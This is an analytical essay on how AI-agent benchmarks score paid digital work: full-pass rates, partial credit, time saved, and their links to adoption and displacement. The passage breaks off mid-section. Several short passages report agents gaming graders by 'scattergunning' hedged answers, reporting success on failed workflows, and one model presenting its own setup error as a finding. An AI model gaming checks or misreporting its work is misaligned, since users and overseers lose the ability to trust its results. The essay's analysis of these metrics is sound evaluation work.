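# Whole-task completion, partial credit and time saved as predictors of AI agents' economic impact

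## What the three kinds of measure count

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a code interpreter, that let it work through many steps without a person directing each one. Researchers test agents by giving them work that people do for pay and scoring the results, partly to forecast the agents' economic impact. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) argues that figures on adoption and economic growth arrive late, whereas a test can show what a model can do before most firms have tried it. But the scores differ widely, so a forecaster has to know what each one counts.

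In February 2026 the top scores on three tests of paid digital work were about 4%, 30% and 74%. Brand and Burnham (2026) compared them in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score on two of the tests, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, so differences between the models explain little of the spread.

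| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Mercor | OpenAI |
| Work | Past freelance projects, mostly with visual output | Tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law | Tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare the output with the freelancer's | A language model checks the output against a rubric (a list of requirements) | Experts compare the output with a professional's |
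| Top score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

The February scores quickly went out of date. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a Remote Labor Index score of 41.3%. Mercor (2026) released a revised APEX-Agents in September, and the top score it now lists, 82.4%, may not be comparable with the old 30%. The February scores are still useful because they cover all three tests at the same point in time.

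Most of the gap between 4% and 74% seems to come from differences in the tasks. Graders on both tests compare the agent's output with a professional's, and Brand and Burnham regard GDPval's combined share of wins and ties as the figure most directly comparable with the Remote Labor Index. But the Remote Labor Index includes animation and product-design projects that took freelancers days, while GDPval includes reports and spreadsheets that take about a day. Some of the gap may also come from the tools. Photoshop and Fusion 360 do not run on the Linux desktop in one of the Remote Labor Index's set-ups, so agents there had to use weaker substitutes.

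APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three, yet its score was far below GDPval's. The scoring explains part of this gap, since an output that misses a single requirement earns nothing. In *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), the best agent met every requirement on 24.0% of tasks and, on the same runs, met 39.5% of the requirements on average, so the scoring rule lowered the score by about 15 points. Adding 15 points to the February figure still leaves it almost 30 short of GDPval, and the remainder presumably reflects the tasks, which the contributors revised against frontier models to make them harder. This comparison is rough, because an average of requirements met is not the same measure as a share of wins and ties, but it suggests that the choice of work affected the February scores more than the choice of scoring rule did.

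The 15 points do not apply to other tests, though. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried detailed rubrics in preliminary evaluations but dropped them because a deliverable, particularly a design, could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. Partial credit might have raised the score on those projects far above 4%, even though no more of the work would have been good enough to give a client.

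### One batch of reports, three scores

Suppose a bookkeeper writes one monthly report for each of ten clients. Each report has five requirements and takes 60 minutes by hand, so the batch takes 600 minutes. An agent drafts all ten. Four drafts meet all five requirements, four miss one, and two miss three.

The full-pass rate is the share of tasks on which the output meets every requirement, with no credit for anything less. For $N$ tasks, where task $i$ has $n_i$ requirements and the output meets $k_i$ of them:

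$$\text{full-pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[k_i = n_i]$$

The bracket is worth 1 when nothing is missing and 0 otherwise, so the bookkeeper's agent scores 4 out of 10, or 40%.

Several published figures are similar to this one. The Remote Labor Index's automation rate is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's deliverable, taken as a whole, to be at least as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a reasonable client. GDPval's win-or-tie rate is the share of tasks on which expert graders rate the AI's output as good as or better than a human expert's. The standard therefore depends on the quality of the human's work, and an output can lose the comparison and still be usable. When other experts re-graded the tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". A time horizon fixes the success rate at one half and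 reports the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which a model reaches that rate.

The partial-credit score is the average share of requirements that the output meets:

$$\text{partial-credit score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{k_i}{n_i}$$

The ten drafts meet 20 + 16 + 4 = 40 of 50 requirements, which is 80%. The usual reason for reporting this figure is that pass/fail scoring is too coarse for long tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents operating a computer, has about 27 checkpoints per task. The paper notes that pass/fail scoring gives the same zero to an agent that got nowhere and to one that missed a final verification step. Vidgen and colleagues add that partial credit can be more informative for training a model because it registers small improvements.

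A partial-credit score also depends heavily on how the test's designers divide the task. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), on web agents, has three partial-credit formulas alongside its full-pass rate. If an output has two checkpoints, and the agent gets the only step in one right and six of the nine steps in the other, the full-pass score is 0. Crediting only complete checkpoints gives 50%, pooling all ten steps gives 70%, and averaging the fraction within each checkpoint gives 83%. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), another web test, also counts every item that depends on a failed item as failed, which lowers the score.

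Time saved is the human time a task takes without AI minus the human time it takes with AI:

$$\text{time saved} = H - (B + C + R)$$

Here $H$ is the time the task takes by hand, $B$ the time spent briefing the agent, $C$ the time spent checking whether the output is acceptable, and $R$ the time spent making a failed output acceptable. Suppose the bookkeeper spends 5 minutes briefing and 10 minutes checking per report, fixes each near miss in 10 minutes, and redoes the two bad drafts from scratch. The total is 50 + 100 + 40 + 120 = 310 minutes, which is 290 minutes (48%) less than doing all the reports by hand.

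None of these three numbers determines the others, and two variations on the batch show how much they can diverge. In the first, the drafts are identical but the errors are deep in the figures, so each check takes 30 minutes and each near miss takes 40 minutes to fix. In the second, every draft misses exactly one requirement, and the original checking and repair times apply.

| Batch | Full-pass rate | Partial-credit score | Time saved |
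|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 80% | 290 minutes (48%) |
| Errors hard to find and fix | 40% | 80% | −30 minutes (−5%) |
| Every draft a near miss | 0% | 80% | 350 minutes (58%) |

The near-miss batch has the worst possible full-pass rate and the largest saving. This result does depend on the bookkeeper being able to patch a draft. Patwardhan and colleagues use a harsher assumption, in which the expert redoes the whole task whenever the model's output loses to the human one:

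$$\text{expected time} = M + C + (1-w)H$$

where $M$ is the model's running time and $w$ its win rate. On that assumption a miss is a miss however near it was, and time saved becomes a function of the success rate once the other times are fixed. If the bookkeeper worked this way, the original batch would save 90 minutes instead of 290, and the near-miss batch would lose 150. The same formula takes GPT-5 on GDPval from 90 times faster than an expert, counting only running time, to 1.12 times faster.

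Time saved also depends on when the clock stops. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes two analysts with the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks it against the source filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the look of it and finishes in six, saving more measured time but passing two errors on to somebody else. Lijo, an independent researcher, proposes that studies report time saved alongside the change in the share of finished work containing a defect, and the break-even point at which the time spent dealing with added defects cancels the saving. In Lijo's example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but adds three defects per hundred tasks, so it breaks even when a defect takes 600 minutes to deal with later (18 ÷ 0.03). This accounting seems right, but it needs an independent audit of the finished work.

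### Two other ways of giving partial credit

Some tests mix the measures. TheAgentCompany, which Xu, Song and colleagues introduced in *TheAgentCompany* (2024), puts agents to work in a simulated software firm with 175 tasks, internal websites and simulated colleagues. Each task has checkpoints worth a set number of points, and the score for a task is

$$S_{\text{partial}} = 0.5\cdot\frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5\cdot S_{\text{full}}$$

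where $S_{\text{full}}$ is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. In their worked example an agent has to manage a sprint, a short planned cycle of programming work. It moves the unfinished issues (2 points of 2), notifies the people responsible (1 of 1), and copies the code but fails to run the coverage script (1 of 2). It never produces the summary report (0 of 2) or responds to the manager's feedback (0 of 1). Four points out of eight would be 50% under plain partial credit. With the finishing bonus withheld, the score is 25%.

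Averaged over a whole test, this formula gives a score halfway between the full-pass rate and the points-based partial-credit score. In a later revision of the paper, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a full-pass rate of 30.3% and a score of 39.3%, which implies that it earned about 48% of the available points. The 39.3% therefore understates the share of the work done and overstates the share of tasks finished. Xu and colleagues chose the bonus to give a strong incentive for finishing, and the one-half weight does not correspond to any cost that an employer would face.

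Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, tie credit to the user's costs more closely. Their test, from the Chinese company Baidu, has 100 office tasks averaging 2.32 hours of human work. A file has to pass a usability gate before anything else counts: if it will not open, or nobody can edit it, the task scores zero. After that the agent gains 1, 3 or 5 points for each requirement it meets, depending on how long and hard the item would be for a person, and loses 1, 3 or 5 for damage that the user would have to repair. The task score is the net total, floored at zero, divided by the maximum positive total. Zhou and colleagues then multiply each task's score by its human hours, or by an estimate of its market price, and add up the results:

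$$\text{Score}_{\text{time}} = \sum_t H_t\cdot\text{Score}(t) \qquad \text{Score}_{\text{price}} = \sum_t P_t\cdot\text{Score}(t)$$

An agent that earns 14 of 20 points on a four-hour task but loses 4 for scrambling the layout scores 50% and gets credit for two hours.

The top-ranked model depends on how tasks are weighted. GLM-5.2 had the best unweighted score among the models, 17.91 against 17.51 for Qwen3.7-Plus. Qwen3.7-Plus was ahead when tasks were weighted by hours (34.73 against 30.13, out of roughly 232) or by price ($106.50 against $93.51, out of roughly $686), because it did relatively better on the longer and more expensive tasks.

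Those hours are not hours saved, however, because the sum does not subtract the time a person needs to find out which parts of a file are good. The scoring is also strict. The human baseline scored only 27.79, even though it used the best submission per task from junior workers whose files had already passed an expert's quality check. A model's score of 18 is therefore more informative as a fraction of 28, and cannot mean that 18% of the model's work was acceptable.

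### The unit of work

All of these formulas assume a chosen unit of work, which is the level at which a test judges completion: a step, a task, a project or a whole job. A cash machine that never jams has a full-pass rate of 100% if the unit is "dispense cash", but zero if the unit is "be a bank teller", because it cannot open a business account or sort out a disputed payment. If handing out cash took up 30% of a teller's hours (an illustrative figure), the machine's partial credit for the whole job would be 30%.

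Larger tasks lower the full-pass rate even when the agent's skill is constant. If an agent gets each requirement right nine times in ten, and its errors are independent, it completes 66% of tasks with four requirements and 12% of tasks with twenty. Real errors cluster, so the rate falls less than this. On APEX-Agents, where tasks average about four requirements, meeting 39.5% of requirements would give a full-pass rate of around 2% if errors were independent. The actual rate was 24.0%, though tasks with a single requirement account for some of the difference. Full-pass rates still fall as tasks get larger, which is one reason to expect lower scores on tests made of whole projects.

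None of the tests in the February comparison uses a job as its unit. Xu and colleagues warn against using their results to judge whether any particular job faces full automation, because they did not cover all the tasks of any occupation. The three tests that Brand and Burnham reviewed have a similar limit. Their tasks are self-contained and the instructions are settled in advance, so Brand and Burnham think even a perfect score would suggest that people would delegate and check more work while the profession remained.

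Estimates for whole occupations usually rely on exposure instead, which is the estimated share of an occupation's work that a technology could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. Exposure typically comes from rating written descriptions of tasks, so an occupation can have high exposure before any agent has completed a day of its work.

### Adoption, displacement, wages and output

"Economic impact" covers at least four outcomes, and a score that is a good guide to one can be useless for another. Adoption is the use of a technology in paid work, which researchers measure by users, firms or share of output. Displacement is a fall in the human labor hired for a task or occupation because a machine does the work. Wages are what the remaining workers earn per hour, and output is how much they and the machines produce.

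In the near-miss batch, time saved is a better guide to adoption than the full-pass rate. The agent saves the bookkeeper 350 minutes a month, which is a strong reason to use it, but a forecaster who looked only at the full-pass rate of 0% would expect no adoption.

Time saved per report is not enough to predict displacement. Each report now takes 25 minutes of human work instead of 60. If clients want the same ten reports, the hours of bookkeeping they pay for fall by 58%. If cheaper reports lead them to order 24, the hours stay the same, output rises by 140%, and there is no displacement. The outcome also depends on how demand responds to price, which no test of an agent measures. Wages are even harder to predict from a score. They might rise if spotting the flaw in a plausible draft takes more experience than writing the report did, or fall if a less experienced person can do the checking.

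The full-pass rate matters most for displacement when it is high enough that people stop checking. At 40%, the bookkeeper still has to read all ten drafts because nothing shows which four are good. In Lijo's model of checking, if it takes 5 minutes on average to find an error, 10 to repair one, and 600 to deal with one that slips through, checking is worth the time until fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. On those numbers, raising the full-pass rate from 40% to 90% would shorten the bookkeeper's day, but the client could sensibly take the report straight from the agent only if the rate were above 99%.

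## Two scores from the same agent runs: Agents' Last Exam, APEX-Agents and Epoch's own work

Published results for several tests of AI agents include both a full-pass rate and a partial-credit score. When both scores come from the same runs, the whole difference between them comes from the scoring rule.

### Agents' Last Exam

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), a group led from the University of California, Berkeley, released Agents' Last Exam in June. More than 250 industry experts helped build it, contributing past projects of their own that had taken days or weeks. The tasks cover 55 fields of computer-based work, and each has to be a whole workflow. For example, moving a running cheetah into footage of a race is suitable because it combines tracking, masking, compositing and color matching, while applying a color filter to a video is too small.

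The agent works on a virtual machine that contains the input files and the professional software. When the agent stops, a script compares its output with a reference solution it could not see and gives the output a score between 0 and 1. A task is a full pass if it receives full credit, and the mean score is the average over all tasks.

The most common kind of script begins with a yes-or-no gate, like the one in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*. In a task to program a cutting machine, the gate might require that the tool never collides with anything. A program that passes is scored on how closely the machined surface matches the reference, and one that fails gets zero, however accurate it is otherwise. The mean score is therefore stricter than a plain count of requirements met, and some zeros may be for nearly finished work.

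Sun and colleagues sort the public tasks into three tiers. Near-Term has tasks that current agents can partly complete, Full-Spectrum has at least one task from every field, and Last-Exam has the hardest. The best overall full-pass rate in the paper, 24.0%, went to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5. Its results by tier were:

| Tier | Tasks | Full-pass rate | Mean score | Mean score on failed tasks |
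|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% | 43% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% | 17% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0% | 11.2% | 11% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. On Near-Term, passed tasks contribute 38.1 points to the mean score, so the other 26.6 points come from the 61.9% of tasks that Codex failed, an average of 43% each. Failed outputs on the harder tiers earned much less. The gates may explain some of this, but Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of another agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and attributed about three quarters of them to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Such outputs probably contain little worth repairing.

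The choice of measure can also change the ranking. Sun and colleagues ran the same GPT-5.5 model in ALE-Claw, a stripped-down agent program they wrote. On Near-Term, ALE-Claw passed fewer tasks than Codex (32.8% against 38.1%) but had a higher mean score (67.4% against 64.7%).

Scores have risen since June. Snorkel AI, a company that helps fund the test, publishes the leaderboards. On the archived first version, *Agents' Last Exam*, the top agent is Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, with a full-pass rate of 38.2% and a mean score of 63.2%. On the revised version, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 public tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon had a full-pass rate of 45.9% and a mean score of 77.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead on full passes, with 47.5%. Because the tasks changed, these figures are not exactly comparable with the June series.

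Developers do not always make clear which of the two scores they are quoting. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 59.3% for Agents' Last Exam, which is the model's mean score on the archived leaderboard. Its full-pass rate there is 34.2%. The same page lists 41.4% for AutomationBench, which gives no partial credit. Anyone who reads both figures as shares of tasks finished will wrongly conclude that GPT-6 Astra finished a larger share of tasks on Agents' Last Exam than on AutomationBench.

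### Repeated attempts on APEX-Agents

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so a single full-pass rate doesn't show how consistent the agent is. For the January 2026 APEX-Agents paper, Vidgen and colleagues ran each of eight agents eight times on all 480 tasks. An agent fails a task if it misses any criterion, because the experts who wrote the criteria included only essential requirements.

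Two measures summarize repeated attempts. Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent passes at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the share that it passes on all k. If the agent passes task $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each try, their expected values are:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i^k$$

With k = 1, both are the ordinary full-pass rate. Gemini 3 Flash, the best agent in the paper, had these results:

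| Measure | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|
| Passed on one try (pass@1) | 24.0% |
| Passed at least once in eight (pass@8) | 36.7% |
| Passed on all eight (pass^8) | 13.4% |
| Mean share of criteria met | 39.5% |

If the agent had the same 24% chance of passing every task on each try, it would pass 89% of tasks at least once in eight tries and almost none all eight times. The actual figures are much closer together, so most of the variation is between tasks rather than between tries at the same task. Gemini 3 Flash never passed 63.3% of tasks, always passed 13.4%, and sometimes passed 23.3%. For the average to be 24.0%, it must have passed tasks in that last group a little under half the time.

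Which of these scores matters to an employer depends on how easily someone can recognize a good output. If a quick look is enough, the employer can rerun the agent until it succeeds, and pass@8 is the relevant ceiling. If nobody checks the output, pass^8 is closer to what the employer needs. In legal or financial work, finding the one correct memo among eight could take longer than writing it, so the 36.7% is probably of little use there.

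The later scores are much higher, though not all of the rise comes from better models. In July 2026 Mercor, which runs the test, discovered that models were raising their scores by giving several answers where the task had only one, a practice it calls "scattergunning". This worked because the rubrics checked only whether the right answer appeared. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes three fixes: experts audited the tasks to ensure each had a single findable answer, a new grading model gives zero for any item where the agent hedges, and the instructions now warn agents not to hedge. Some older models lost more than 20% on pass@1 under the new grader.

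Mercor had reported a pass@1 of 49.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, yet in its later announcement, *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*, Opus 5 led with only 43.5%. By then Mercor was removing scores that it thought hedging had inflated, which probably explains why the leading score was lower.

On version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 68.6% on one try. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, passing 56.3% of tasks on all four tries. Gemini 4 Carbon now leads Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* with 84.2%. Bennett and colleagues attribute some of the general increase to clearer tasks, so the climb from 24% to 84% overstates how much the agents improved. Mercor has also changed how it ranks agents. Its older leaderboard page, *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, used mean score, whereas the January paper and version 1.1 use pass@1.

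### Why strict scores can jump

Full-pass rates fall as tasks get larger because the chances of meeting each requirement multiply. If a task has $n$ requirements and the agent meets each one independently with probability $p$, the partial-credit score is $p$ and the full-pass rate is $p^n$. For tasks with ten requirements:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Full-pass rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
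| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The full-pass rate gains less than three points when the partial-credit score rises from 50% to 70%, but it goes from 11% to 60% when the partial-credit score rises from 80% to 95%. An agent could therefore improve steadily for years with a full-pass rate near zero, then go from failing most tasks to passing most of them within one or two model releases. This is the main reason to be careful about extrapolating from a low full-pass rate.

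Real results are less extreme than those in the table. On APEX-Agents, the full-pass rate was 24.0%, ten times the roughly 2.4% expected if errors were independent. One reason is that successes and failures cluster. For example, an agent will tend to get every figure right if it finds the right version of a financial model, and every figure wrong if it starts from the wrong file. Suppose an agent meets 90% of the criteria on two fifths of the tasks and 6% on the rest. Its average is still about 40%, but with four criteria per task it passes 26% of them.

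The other reason is that the number of criteria varies from one to ten, and with only one criterion there is nothing to multiply. Single-criterion tasks are most common in investment banking, where the answer is often one number. Gemini 3 Flash passed 26.7% of the banking tasks, which average 2.9 criteria, and 25.9% of the law tasks, which average 4.6. The gap should have been much larger if single-criterion tasks were the main explanation, which suggests that clustering is more important. However, the banking tasks may be harder in other ways, since a single figure can depend on many intermediate ones.

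The strength of the effect can be measured by the number of independent requirements that would produce the observed scores. For Gemini 3 Flash, solving $0.395^m = 0.24$ gives $m \approx 1.5$, so its results look like those of an agent facing one or two independent requirements per task. The same calculation gives values between 1.5 and 1.6 for all eight agents in the paper, even though their full-pass rates range from 4% to 24%. With an exponent this small, the full-pass rate rises along with the partial-credit score, only somewhat more slowly at first.

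Grading errors also compound across criteria. The language model that graded the January runs wrongly failed 1.9% of the criteria that outputs had met. If those errors were independent, about 7% of perfect outputs on a four-criterion task would fail, but the average partial-credit score for all perfect outputs would drop by only about two points.

### The debate over "emergent" abilities

Researchers had a similar argument about metrics in 2023, over language models in general. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. They found that accuracy on tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbed steeply. If abilities really arrive like this, nobody can predict what the next model will do by studying the current one.

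Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the steepness often came from the metric. An exact-match score counts a five-digit answer as right only if all five digits are right, so smooth improvement on each digit turns into a jump in whole answers. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the jump became a gradual slope. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives no credit for a near miss.

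Wei replied that people often care about exact match. A sum that is only mostly right is of little use, so the jump in usefulness is real even if another metric shows a smooth curve. Later work also suggested that the choice of metric cannot explain every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found tasks on which models performed at chance until their training loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous metrics. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that training smaller models directly on a task made the jump appear earlier, and used this to predict the jump for models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

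For economic forecasts, both sides of this debate seem partly right. An employer who needs the whole answer is affected by the jump whatever its cause, but a smoother measure of the same ability may give some warning of it.

### How much warning partial scores give

The archived leaderboard for Agents' Last Exam offers a rough test, because it has both scores for four successive Claude Opus models in the same agent program, Claude Code. Each cell gives the full-pass rate and then the mean score:

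| Model | Near-Term | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22.4% / 55.8% | 12.7% / 29.1% | 0% / 10.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 43.3% / 64.0% | 23.6% / 43.1% | 2.6% / 14.4% |
| Opus 5 | 49.3% / 80.1% | 29.1% / 47.9% | 13.2% / 19.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 53.7% / 83.9% | 32.7% / 58.4% | 15.8% / 33.9% |

On the Last-Exam tier, the strict score follows the multiplication argument's prediction, at least at first. It rises from zero to one and then five of 38 tasks, while the mean score rises from 10% to 20%. Opus 4.7's strict score of zero alone would have given no basis for extrapolation. Twenty-one of the 45 agent set-ups on Snorkel AI's board have a full-pass rate of zero on this tier, but partial credit still separates them, with mean scores from 0.9% to 10.9%.

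The pattern is less regular in the other columns. From Opus 4.7 to 4.8, the full-pass rate on Near-Term nearly doubled while the mean score rose by eight points. From 4.8 to 5, the mean score rose by 16 points and the full-pass rate by only six. Part of the difference between models may come from their settings, since Opus 4.7 ran at high effort and Opus 5.5 at maximum.

Agents with similar full-pass rates can also have quite different mean scores. Opus 5 passed 13.2% of Last-Exam tasks with a mean score of 19.7%, while Opus 4.7 passed about the same share of Full-Spectrum tasks with a mean score of 29.1%. The exponent was steady on APEX-Agents, but on Near-Term it is about 1.9 for Opus 4.8 and 3.5 for Opus 5.5. So a rising partial score is good evidence that full passes are coming, but it doesn't help much in predicting when.

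### Whether unfinished work should count

Shepard and Salimans (2026) give no credit for partial completion in *AutomationBench* because, they write, "Businesses do not want partially completed workflows." They work at Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications, and their test has agents carry out office workflows across 47 simulated applications.

An example on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* shows what can go wrong. An agent has to mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. The customer database contains three companies called Meridian. The spreadsheets have an old exchange rate and an old customer tier alongside the current ones, and the rules for who gets the notice are in an email that the agent has to find. The grading script then makes six checks:

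- the right deal is marked as won
- the executive team has an email with the correct amount and tier
- the support team has one too, because of an open complaint
- three other mailboxes have received no notice (one check for each)

If the score were the share of checks passed, an agent that did nothing would score 50%, because it would have sent no email to the three wrong mailboxes. An agent that marked the right deal as won but relied on the outdated tier would send the notice to the wrong team and give the wrong tier in the email to support. It would also score 50%, and somebody would have to correct its mistakes. Zapier calculates this share, but only for debugging and training.

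Strict scoring is easier to justify when nobody checks the result, and agents often give no sign that a check is needed. Shepard and Salimans found that in 72% of Opus's failures and 91% of Gemini's, the model reported success. A workflow that stops halfway with an error message is an inconvenience, but if an agent updates half the customer records and reports success, the mistake may go unnoticed for weeks.

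In April 2026 the best score on AutomationBench was 9.9%, by Claude Opus 4.7. Agents did much better on a separate set of simple office workflows with explicit instructions, where even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that scored 1.5% on the main test, passed 97%. Shepard and Salimans had added irrelevant data, similar names and conflicting policies to make the main tasks harder. By late 2026 the top scores in the six business areas ranged from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations.

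Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, also scores agents on Zapier's private tasks, but its *AutomationBench-AA* measures the share of objectives they complete without breaking a rule. Claude Fable 5 scored 48.6% on this measure, against 17.4% under strict scoring in a separate set of runs. Gemini 4 Neon now has the top score, 79.3%. Its strict scores are between 59% and 68% in the four business areas where it leads or ties for the lead. The gap between the two measures seems to have narrowed as the agents improved, which has to happen eventually because neither score can go above 100%.

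Epoch AI gave partial credit when it tested AI on its own staff's work, but still reached a strict conclusion. In February 2026, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand his tasks over to AI for *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), and the AI failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the exercise in October to a wider set of the group's regular work, including graphic design and research planning. The resulting Epoch Automation Reports grade AI output by the standards for employees' work. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average.

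Hong and colleagues call this a failed task because a manager would have rejected or returned every output if an employee had submitted it. They also warn that 65% does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, since the items they met may have been the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models under test. An output like this could meet most of a rubric and still leave a reader who trusted it worse off than having no output at all.

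Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable basic chart in one try most of the time, so Epoch took chart-making out of the evaluation and now partly automates it. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with other tasks as AI reaches 100% on them. But "most of the time" is far below 100%, and far below even the 99% that the bookkeeper's client would need before taking a report unchecked. Epoch could presumably accept a lower rate because its staff can quickly see that a chart is bad and ask for another. The full-pass rate at which people hand over a task therefore depends on how much effort it takes to check the result, and it may be much lower for a chart than for a change to customer records.

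Removing the chart task also affects how to read the later results. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models in November, and that none met the employee standard. If Epoch drops each task once a model can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail, and the full-pass rate will stay near zero however much work Epoch has handed over to models.

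Hong and colleagues suggest that the missing 35% may explain why AI's economic impact has lagged behind its test scores. This is plausible for full handover but less convincing for adoption, because the bookkeeper's near-miss batch saved the most time despite a full-pass rate of zero. Hong and colleagues themselves say that the outputs can be helpful if a person finds and fixes the mistakes.

Besides detecting progress, partial credit might show how many failed outputs are usable drafts. The mean score on failed tasks is a better guide to this than the overall mean, much of which comes from passed tasks. The failed-task mean varies widely, from about 20% for Gemini 3 Flash on APEX-Agents in January to 43% for Codex on the Near-Term tier and 65% in Epoch's own work, where every output fell short. A draft that meets a fifth of its requirements is probably quicker to redo than to fix. One that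 meets two thirds might save an employee several hours, or it might save nothing because it rests on a mistake like the one in the pilot experiment. To tell those two cases apart, evaluators need a record of how long the checking and repair took as well as the rubric score.

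## The Remote Labor Index and the freelance market

The Remote Labor Index does not record repair time either, but economists can observe the market its projects come from. Most are past freelance jobs from Upwork, a website where clients post work and freelancers bid for it. If whole-project tests predicted displacement well, demand on Upwork should have held steady while agents failed almost every project, then dropped first in the kinds of work that agents learned to finish.

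### How the test works

Mazeika and colleagues hired 358 freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work, paying an average of $41 per project. They added some work from other sources and discarded unsuitable projects, which left 240. Each consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished deliverable. The median project originally took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large. One brief asks for five short 3D animations of a pair of earbuds, and another for furniture layouts and bathroom designs based on a scanned floor plan.

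In the October 2025 runs, the agent received the brief and files and was told not to ask questions. Three evaluators then compared the agent's deliverable with the professional's, and each judged whether a reasonable client would reject it as worse, accept it as equally good, or accept it as better. A deliverable counted toward the automation rate if a majority judged that the client would accept it. The agent's version could have a small flaw if the professional's had one too. Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. Evaluations took 11.4 minutes on average, partly because evaluators could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw.

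An example in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows why the Remote Labor Index has no detailed rubrics. The client wants a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, plus realistic renders in two colors of gold. Claude Fable 5 produced a far better ring than earlier models had, but the prongs holding the stone were crude, and a jeweler's client would have sent it back. A rubric could include an item about prongs only if its writer had foreseen that mistake.

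The holistic verdict does not measure how much of a failed project was usable, though the evaluators' written comments give some indication. Mazeika and colleagues sorted these comments by type of problem and found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. Some failures were far from finished, such as an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

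The choice of projects also affects the score. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires a team, contact with the client, or a long wait before anyone can judge the result. They also left out content writing and related categories, reasoning that AIs could already do many of those projects and that including them would reveal little. Excluding this work makes sense for a test meant to track progress, but it lowers the automation rate relative to the whole market, and any forecast of lost wages based on the index has to allow for that.

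### The other three measures

Elo is a rating system from chess. Evaluators compare two agents' deliverables for the same project and pick the one closer to being acceptable, or the better one if both are acceptable. A statistical model turns these choices into ratings, with the human professional fixed at 1,000. If agents A and B have ratings $E_A$ and $E_B$, the chance that evaluators prefer A's work is:

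$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

An Elo lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a head-to-head comparison. Elo can measure progress even among agents that complete almost no projects, because a failed deliverable can still beat a worse one.

Dollars earned is the total price of the projects an agent completes, using what the professional charged. Autoflation is the percentage fall in the cost of buying all the projects if the client uses the cheapest acceptable option for each:

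$$\text{autoflation} = 1 - \frac{\sum \min\left(\text{cost}(H),\ \min_j \text{cost}(AI_j)\right)}{\sum \text{cost}(H)}$$

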